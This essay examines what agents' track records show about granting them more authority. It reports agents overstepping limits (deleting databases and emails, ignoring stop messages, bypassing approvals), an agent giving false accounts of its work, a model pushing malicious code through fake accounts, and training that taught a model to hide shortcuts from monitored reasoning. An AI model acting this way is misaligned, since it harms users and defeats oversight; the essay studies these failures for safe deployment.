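All of these calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones, and a model update can suddenly make that assumption false. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault may introduce another, which could be much worse. After an update, the shop should still count the old record as evidence but give it less weight. How much less depends partly on the developer's history of updates. If the last twenty all left the failure rate the same or lower, the twenty-first probably will too, and the shop can keep more of the old count.

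A change in the work is easier to miss because the agent itself hasn't changed. Suppose only 15 of the 300 clean refunds were disputed. The upper limit on the failure rate is 1% for refunds overall but about 18% for disputes, so the shop has learned very little about whether the agent can handle a day of nothing but disputes. Higher stakes lower the break-even failure rate and can also attract different people. Once fraudsters learn that an agent can pay out $20,000 on its own, they will send it kinds of requests that customers seeking $200 never did.

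Cases may also fail together. If the 300 refunds came in 30 batches, and one misreading of the policy would have ruined a whole batch, the shop has only 30 independent cases and the limit is nearly 10%. Running many copies of an agent builds up a record faster, but the copies share their faults, so the loss in a bad week can be far larger than you would expect from the average failure rate.

Then there are the failures that nobody notices. If people catch only a share d of them, an apparently clean record gives a limit of

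p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

Dissanayake and colleagues measured a d of 0.39 among programmers. With that value, 300 clean-looking cases give a limit of 2.6%, and the shop needs about 770 for a limit of 1%. Delay has a similar effect. A customer who was wrongly refused may complain a month later, so last week's refund decisions shouldn't count as clean yet.

Records from supervised work are especially easy to misread. Suppose the agent gets 5% of refunds wrong and reviewers correct four-fifths of those before the money goes out. Customers see a 1% error rate, which will rise to 5% without the reviewers. The shop can avoid this mistake by scoring the agent's original proposals. That works well for single decisions but less well for long tasks, where an early correction can prevent later errors. If a user stops an AI travel agent from booking the wrong train, the record won't show whether it would then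 have booked a hotel for the wrong night. A small unsupervised trial would give better evidence. The shop could let the agent settle a random 5% of its smallest refunds alone and check them thoroughly afterwards.

### Near-misses, reversals and overrides

An organisation that counts only serious failures ignores most of what it could learn, because minor ones happen far more often. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the human death rate, but only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human injury rate.

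Near-misses, in which something went wrong without causing harm, help in deciding whether to lift a restriction. Suppose the agent has made 10,000 refunds without a large loss, which gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the rate of large losses. The log also shows that the spending cap blocked 40 attempts to pay far too much. Those attempts are 0.4% of the total, well above the break-even rate for $20,000 refunds, so the shop should keep the cap. If the shop had looked only at losses, the agent would have seemed safe because the cap had prevented them.

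Overrides, where a person blocks or changes what the agent proposed, are harder to interpret. The person may have been wrong, or may have preferred another acceptable answer. To check, a second reviewer could judge a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the agent. A falling override rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers have stopped reading its proposals. Reversals, where someone later undoes a completed action, don't depend on whether the reviewer was paying attention when approving it. But they arrive late, and they leave out mistakes that were too minor to be worth undoing or that couldn't be undone.

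### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes an unusually full record of an AI system working without a person at the controls. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

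| Crashes involving | Waymo | Average human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag going off | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. In the table of failures above, the upper limit for three crashes is 7.8, and even 7.8 serious crashes instead of 58 would be a reduction of about 87%. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

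It's also risky to estimate rare harms from common ones. About 6% of the human injury crashes were serious, compared with about 2% of Waymo's. Applying the human proportion to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. For another system, the same method could underestimate serious harm.

The human figures come from police records for passenger cars in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the injury reduction would still be roughly three-quarters. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use the adjustment.

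The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder comparison, but Waymo points out that nobody knows how many miles they drive. Some of Waymo's advantage could also have come from using newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* reports on a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which, according to its summary, injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving recent-model cars, so the age of the cars explains very little. The average driver is a sensible comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend would want the comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

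### One record for many versions

Waymo combines the results of every software version, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. A passenger rides with the current version, which may be better or worse than the average. By the rule of three, a new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash before Waymo could show it was no worse than human drivers on that measure. The fleet now covers that distance in about four weeks, based on the roughly 100 million miles it added in the first half of 2026.

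A good argument for combining the versions is that the record then tests how the company updates its software. The results have held up through many updates and several new cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the earlier journal papers, which found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles, close to today's 82%, and large reductions again at 56.7 million. Waymo uses tests and a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and doesn't treat the record as proof of that. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

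Waymo's figures also reflect the work of remote staff, whom the cars can contact for help in confusing situations. The figures would not automatically apply to a company that used the same software with fewer people on call.

It is not yet known whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The 271.3 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways. Average American drivers would have killed about three people over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to judge deaths separately, and counts them with serious injuries.

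### School buses and closed freeways

In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing lights. Its recall filing reported no collisions, so these violations don't appear in the crash figures. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but almost a year later the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents in NHTSA's files happened after the installation date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about assuming that a fix has succeeded applies here, and 271 million miles of low crash rates don't show whether this one did.

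A different weakness appeared on California's freeways, where Waymo had tested for years before it began offering public rides in November 2025. On 11 November 2026 the state banned its driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction-site incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it stopped its freeway service in other states too. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year.

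Days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for mishandling intersections where a person directs traffic. Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Every car had the same faults, so the problem wasn't limited to one vehicle as it would be with a human driver who misreads a row of cones.

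If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways too, the ban will cause injuries by moving passengers into human-driven cars, and nobody will trace those injuries to the ban. We can't tell from Waymo's street record whether they are, because it excludes freeways, and the company says it hasn't yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. California was right to treat freeway driving as a separate grant of authority that needed its own evidence.

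To get the permission back, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The number of closures its cars encounter is a more useful measure of that than total mileage, since a car can drive thousands of freeway miles without meeting a closed lane. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, Waymo would need about 3,000 varied encounters in which cars running the repaired software never entered a closure.

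## Overstepping granted authority in tests and incidents

How often an AI system oversteps its current limits is direct evidence of how it would treat wider ones. Waymo's cars overstepped theirs when they entered a closed freeway lane, because the closure limited where they were allowed to drive, even though the company says they hit nobody.

The earlier sections mostly cover signals of how well a system does its work. But when an organisation widens a system's authority, it also starts to rely on the system to stay within its limits. While a shop's staff approve every refund, they can catch an agent that ignores a $200 limit. Once they stop, the shop depends on the agent to keep to the limit, or on software that blocks larger refunds. Even a small grant of authority has limits, so the shop can see whether the agent keeps to them before removing any checks.

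Staying within a limit shows little if the agent never had a reason to exceed it, so the shop should count the occasions when overstepping would have been the easier way to finish the job. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 300 such occasions without an overstep to bring the upper bound on its overstepping rate to 1%. Attempts that software blocks also count as oversteps, such as the oversized refunds the spending cap stopped in the earlier example.

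### Why a harmless overstep counts

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks an agent which emails in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The deleted emails are promotions, so she loses nothing important, and a test that counted only harm would pass the agent even though she had only asked for suggestions.

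She was lucky in which emails the agent deleted. Suppose one in 50 unauthorised deletions destroys something important. An agent that makes 20 of them has a 67% chance of doing no harm. If it does no harm, a test that measures only harm would rate it as highly as an agent that made no unauthorised deletions, whereas counting the deletions would show the difference.

Zhang and colleagues used 91 pairs of tasks to test whether agents are more careful when overstepping would do direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Only one task in each pair carried that risk. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% on the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four models tested, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when harm was possible (17.9% against 24.4%). The other three were not clearly more careful, so a firm could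 learn a fair amount about their harmful oversteps by counting harmless ones.

### How the benchmark defines authorisation

The researchers started with 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions, taken from news reports, online forums, legal and policy documents, and research papers. For each case they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as completing the task, and the specific actions the instruction did not authorise. In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account. If it posts sensitive code in a reply and then reports the correct fix, it has completed the task but overstepped its authority.

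The team turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare, travel and finance, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The pressure might be a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the authorised route, an old instruction that no longer applies, or an urgent item next to the ones the user mentioned. In 118 tasks it was a message planted by an attacker. Agents could finish every task without overstepping. The test environment didn't block unauthorised actions, because the researchers wanted to see whether agents would refrain from them. A language model played the user, replying only when the agent contacted it and refusing any out-of-scope proposal.

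Zhang and colleagues tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its work). Each of the 24 configurations attempted every task once, for 6,864 runs in total, and another model judged whether any of the listed actions had happened. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, and the rate for individual configurations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%.

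A human reviewer independently labelled 100 of the runs and agreed with the model's label on 97. In one disputed run, the user had asked the agent to send a list of performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The reviewer considered this an overstep, while the model classed the extra details as context. Two managers might well disagree about it, so a firm that wants to measure overstepping first has to specify the agent's limits precisely.

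Every task in the benchmark contains a pressure that could lead an agent to overstep. Many everyday tasks don't, so the paper goes too far when it says that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an overstep on one of them. The benchmark could also miss oversteps, since it counted only the actions on each task's list. Its runs had a five-minute deadline, so it can't show what happens over days of work. The 19.2% overstep rate is more useful for comparing agents under pressure than for predicting how often one will overstep in a particular office.

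### What predicts overstepping

The table combines each model's results across all harnesses and both levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Asked the user before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 8.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 30.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but GLM 5.3 overstepped about one and a half times as often. Across the 24 configurations, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated. Four models are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, but Barres and colleagues tested discretion, which also involves keeping to limits, and found that it too was only weakly related to general capability. A firm therefore can't use a high completion score as evidence that an agent will respect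 its limits.

More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overstepping either. At the higher effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, but Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. The harness, the software around the model, mattered for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third, so a firm that changes the harness should test the model again.

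In 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the kind of pressure, agents overstepped their authority in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% of runs in which an attacker had planted a message. The rate may be lower under attack because developers train models to resist attacks. A firm that tests an agent only against attackers will miss the conditions in which it is more likely to overstep.

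Agents also seem to overstep repeatedly in some situations and rarely in others. The researchers had every configuration repeat 30 of the tasks three times, and at least one overstep occurred in 24.3% of the 720 combinations of configuration and task. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would have been about 47%. A few repeated tests may therefore show a firm in which situations to withhold authority.

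### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent that is unsure of its authority can ask the user. In the benchmark, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the other runs. A more careful agent might both ask more and overstep less, so this doesn't prove that asking prevented oversteps. The simulated user also answered promptly and had instructions to refuse every out-of-scope request, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved about 40% of such requests.

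In 313 runs, an agent both overstepped and asked the user something. In 214 of those, it asked its first question only after it had overstepped. A firm that only counted questions would give the agent credit for these late questions.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for user complaints. They found 6,623 descriptions of failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. In 498 of these descriptions an agent acted outside the task, in 276 it took a consequential step without asking, and in 88 it bypassed a safety or security control. Only 81 were complaints about agents that asked for permission they didn't need.

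Reddit posts about agents asking too little outnumber posts about them asking too much by three to one, but this ratio doesn't show how often each failure happens. The researchers also showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many of these users had encountered it. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a needless question. The users also rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5 on average, and bypassed security controls as the most serious, at 4.2.

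An agent that asks permission for every action will never overstep, but its needless questions take up people's time. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of an agent's 100 actions need permission. One agent asks about all 100. Another misses two that need permission and asks about two that don't, so it asks 20 questions and oversteps twice. If each question takes $2 of someone's time, the first agent's questions cost $200 and the second's cost $40. The first agent is the better choice only if an overstep costs more than $80 on average and the person answering reads the hundredth question as carefully as the first. A test of restraint should therefore report needless questions as well as oversteps.

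Mittal and colleagues also found that the failures users considered most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice. These included bypassing controls and taking consequential steps without asking. A user's impression that an agent has always kept to its limits is therefore weak evidence, and a log of its actions would be better.

### Surveys of firms

Organisations keep more records than individual users, but they also miss some incidents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope. According to TechInformed, that figure comprises 29% who reported a measurable effect on the organisation and 36% who reported a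 near-miss that someone caught before it did material harm.

The 65% is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure how often agents overstep. A firm would have a 65% chance of at least one overstep after about 10,500 actions if its agents overstepped once in 10,000 actions, or after about 105 if they overstepped once in 100. Without a count of actions, we can't use the survey to distinguish between these rates. The third of firms that knew of no overstep may also have missed some, because 46% of all respondents said they couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the previous 30 days.

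The survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, sells products for controlling agents and benefits if firms worry about them. An earlier survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), reports that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations, based on 445 responses from late 2025. It has the same weakness, because Zenity, another security vendor, paid for it and helped write the questions. The rise from 53% to 65% isn't evidence of a trend, because the two surveys asked different people different questions.

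Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% restricted agents to the access they needed. In several well-known incidents, a single bad decision by an agent led to a serious loss because the agent had excess access.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not to change anything, but Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

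Nobody seems to have gathered evidence that the agent could safely work with live data. It had access because Replit's platform didn't automatically separate the live database from the one used for development. The freeze then restricted what the agent was allowed to do but left its access unchanged. Checking whether the agent could still write to the live database during the freeze would have revealed the danger without requiring anyone to predict the agent's behaviour.

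The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. This was false, and he recovered the data himself. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent said it had panicked. That explanation is poor evidence of what caused the failure, because it came from the same system that had just been wrong about the recovery.

Lemkin may have had an earlier warning. NDTV says he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. If he saw this before the deletion, it was a good reason to restrict the agent, because a user can't supervise an agent through its own reports if they are false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would protect the live data even if the agent ignored its instructions again.

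### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had more evidence when she gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her real inbox in February 2026. For weeks she had used it on a small test inbox, where it suggested which emails to archive or delete and waited for approval. She gave it the instruction "don't action until I tell you to" for her real inbox, but it began deleting emails.

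Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, reproduces her account. Over about three minutes she sent messages from her phone that included "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by the time she stopped it.

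Yue thinks the real inbox was too big for the agent's working memory. When the memory fills up, the software compacts it by replacing earlier material with a shorter version, and she thinks her instruction to wait was lost in the process. She wasn't certain of this. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but might have missed something.

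If she is right, no number of clean results on the test inbox could have revealed the problem, because that inbox was too small to trigger compaction. In IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue calls the incident a "rookie mistake" and says that weeks of success had made her overconfident.

A trial on a disposable copy of the inbox would probably have exposed the failure without harming the real one. She could also have checked whether a stop message from her phone worked while the agent was busy. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes this kind of pressure, in which a large amount of ordinary material can obscure or push out a limit the user set early on. Permission to read emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox even if the agent had forgotten the instruction.

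### Access meant for something else

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that a database deletion matching this case took nine seconds. Wang and colleagues explain that the agent, which ran in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate system for trying out changes. It used an access token issued for managing web domains, but the token also let it delete live data. The agent also deleted the backups on the same hosting service.

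The decision to let an agent work unsupervised in staging was reasonable, because mistakes there usually do little harm. But the token also gave the agent authority over the live system, which nobody had decided to grant. The company could have discovered this by listing what the token allowed, but not from the agent's record in staging, however long and spotless. Monitoring would have been too slow, because the company had only seconds to react. In the EMA survey, only 32% of firms said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action even within minutes.

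Wang and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working on a bug with elevated access that the company had given to an engineer. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but this access let Kiro bypass that rule. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

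The evidence behind that access concerned the engineer's role and judgement, and none of it applied to Kiro. Amazon also had a direct warning, because this was at least the second such disruption within months, but it tightened its review requirements only after this one. An organisation that gives an agent an employee's account should expect the agent to have all of that employee's powers, including the power to skip checks.

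### What incident collections can show

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public repositories of AI failures into 12 overlapping types. The most common type, with 261 incidents, was an agent going beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These figures can't be turned into a failure rate, because the repositories don't record the occasions when nothing went wrong. Yue's experience alone doesn't show how common such failures are either. It might be a rare accident if agents have sorted a million inboxes, but it should worry anyone who uses one if they have sorted only a hundred.

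The reports are also selective. News outlets cover dramatic incidents, such as the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but are unlikely to cover a few deleted promotional emails. Incident collections therefore leave out most harmless oversteps, which are probably the most plentiful evidence of how agents treat their limits. The two repositories also overlap little in the public cases they hold. Wang and colleagues compared 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both.

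Some entries get important facts wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) says the deletion caused permanent data loss, but Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data. The OECD labels the entry's summary as AI-generated. Neither repository that Wang and colleagues used records what a decision-maker would most want to know: how much autonomy an agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, and whether there was an approval step.

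A single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard is inadequate. After the Replit incident, a firm shouldn't assume that telling an agent to change nothing will protect a live database. The firm can also turn the incident into a test, as Zhang and colleagues did with their 44 cases, and run it many times on the agent it plans to use. This would show how often the agent overstepped and how often it had the opportunity, which an incident report can't show. The results would predict the agent's conduct at work well only if it behaves the same way when it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test, discussed in the next section, raises the same question.

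## Whether conduct under testing predicts conduct in use

Suppose the shop's refund agent stays within its spending cap in all 300 tests, which puts the rate at which it exceeds the cap in such tests below about 1%. The shop wants to know what the agent will do with real money once nobody checks its work. The tests are evidence of that only if the agent behaves the same way in both situations, and it may not if it recognises that it is being tested.

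### Two agents that pass the same tests

Suppose there are two types of agent. Dependable agents keep to their limits both in tests and in use, while undependable ones keep to them in most or all tests but overstep in use. An undependable agent may have learned in training to show restraint only in situations that look like tests, so it can behave this way without planning to deceive anyone.

The shop can't see which type it has. Before testing, it puts the chance that the agent is dependable at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the agent passes a test:

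new odds = old odds × (chance a dependable agent passes / chance an undependable agent passes)

If dependable and undependable agents both pass every test, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many tests the shop runs. If undependable agents instead fail 10% of tests and dependable ones fail none, each pass multiplies the odds by 1/0.9, and 30 passes in a row raise them to about 94 to 1. The table shows the chance that the agent is dependable.

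| Undependable agent's failure rate in tests | After 10 clean tests | After 30 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 82% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Thirty tests that can expose an undependable agent provide as much evidence as 300 that rarely do. As with professional examinations, a failure is much stronger evidence that an agent is undependable than a pass is that it is dependable.

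### Starting small

People who don't know whether to trust each other often begin with a small loan or a trial order. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Joel Watson, 1999) models two such partners, who begin at low stakes and raise them as long as neither betrays the other. Low stakes limit what an honest partner can lose. They can also lead a dishonest partner to betray early, because one who waits for a bigger prize may be betrayed first.

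The analogy holds for losses, since a shop that starts with $20 refunds can lose only a little on each mistake. But small refunds help identify undependable agents only if those agents sometimes overstep at $20. A software agent has no obvious reason to hurry, and the shop won't cheat it first, so the pressures that expose a dishonest partner early are mostly missing. An accident of training might also make an agent overstep only on large sums, leaving its record on small sums spotless. Raising the cap in small steps is still sensible, but a clean record at $20 is mainly evidence about refunds of around $20.

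### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or suspicion, that someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, looked for it in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as intended, whereas a capability evaluation tests what it can do.)

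At worst, an undependable model would behave well whenever it considered that it might be in a test. If it failed 10% of the remaining tests, which make up about 4% of the total, it would fail only 0.4% of all tests. The shop would then need about 790 clean results to learn what it could otherwise have learned from 30. The real effect could be much smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it without acting differently.

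A model's suspicion that it is being tested makes test results a worse guide to its conduct in use only if the suspicion is more common in tests than in real work. A model that suspected a test in 96% of its real sessions, as well as in 96% of its tests, could hardly reserve its good behaviour for tests. The nearest available figure for real work is much lower. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models reasoned that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. These were different models, and suspecting a simulation is slightly different from suspecting a test, but the gap is so wide that tests probably do look different to a model from ordinary work.

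Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI distinguish two suspicions that can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in use, while one that suspects its conduct is being tested may misbehave less. Similarly, a clerk who thinks the refund system is a training copy may try things that would be reckless with real money, but a clerk who thinks the manager is watching will be extra careful.

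Counting how often a model suspects it is being tested doesn't show how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, says a model has evaluation invariance if it behaves the same whether or not it believes someone is testing it. Such a model could recognise every test and still give reliable evidence. Anthropic asks for this property in its published principles for Claude, but cheema argues that the company has given little or no estimate of how far Mythos 5.2 departs from it, or even in which direction.

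### The July 2026 test

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that AISI ran in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, as in capture-the-flag security contests. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. The model believed its surroundings were fake, but in 9 of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

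In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

A charitable explanation is that the model made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access. When the model's working memory fills up, it relies on a summary of its earlier work, and they started from the summary taken just before it submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 clarifications into the summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise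 or that the internet was real. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it kept attacking, or preparing to attack, in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly instructing it not to attack, and it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

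In this setting, the model's answers did not predict its conduct, because they changed completely while the attacks continued at the same rate. A firm that asks an agent about its limits before giving it more authority could therefore get all the right answers from an agent that will ignore those limits. The explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts about harm, so a firm should state its limits outright rather than leave the agent to infer them. But the prohibition still failed in 12% of runs, so it cannot replace software that blocks the action.

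Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said a real person would be harmed. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answers and conduct.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

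When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, it often gave bad reasons. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes even cited the fact that dates on different websites agreed, which one would expect of the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the task continue. They think the model probably engaged in motivated reasoning, and suggest that its training may have rewarded conclusions that help finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports them. They had no access to the details of that training, so their explanation of the cause is a hypothesis. But it is hard to explain the errors as mere confusion, since a confused model should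 sometimes have mistaken simulated people for real ones.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model said that nothing was real. Discounting such misconduct would be convenient for a developer, but the July incident is a strong argument against doing so, because the model was wrong and the maintainer existed.

### Did the newer models improve?

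The replays all began from one incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 other simulated security exercises and ran eight models through them between two and five times each. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when a model didn't try, why it stopped.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping, from its reasoning |
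|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to carry out the attack, so its zero gives little reassurance about what it would do with more access or skill. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the attack was outside its task, which is the reason a firm would hope for.

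The newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the later improvement came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

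Looking only at the runs in which a model didn't suspect a test can leave too few to rule out frequent failures. If a model raises the suspicion in 96% of 300 runs, only 12 remain, and the failure rate could still be 20% even if all 12 are clean. Those 12 may also be unusual in other ways, such as being the easiest exercises.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. But its attacks were still outside its assigned task, and after the July incident it would be rash to assume that it attacks only when it is right about being in a simulation.

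All of these figures come from security exercises with hacking safeguards switched off, which are nothing like processing refunds, so they can't be used to estimate how often the shop's agent will overstep. They do show that a leading model can give good answers and still behave badly, so the shop should check its agent for this.

### Training that spoils a signal

Many developers look for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to leave things out of it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Afterwards the model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2%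 to 36.4%.

The model could lower the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving out a sentence is often easier than solving the problem properly. A developer who counted only open mentions of shortcuts would have seen a large improvement just as the count was becoming less trustworthy. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

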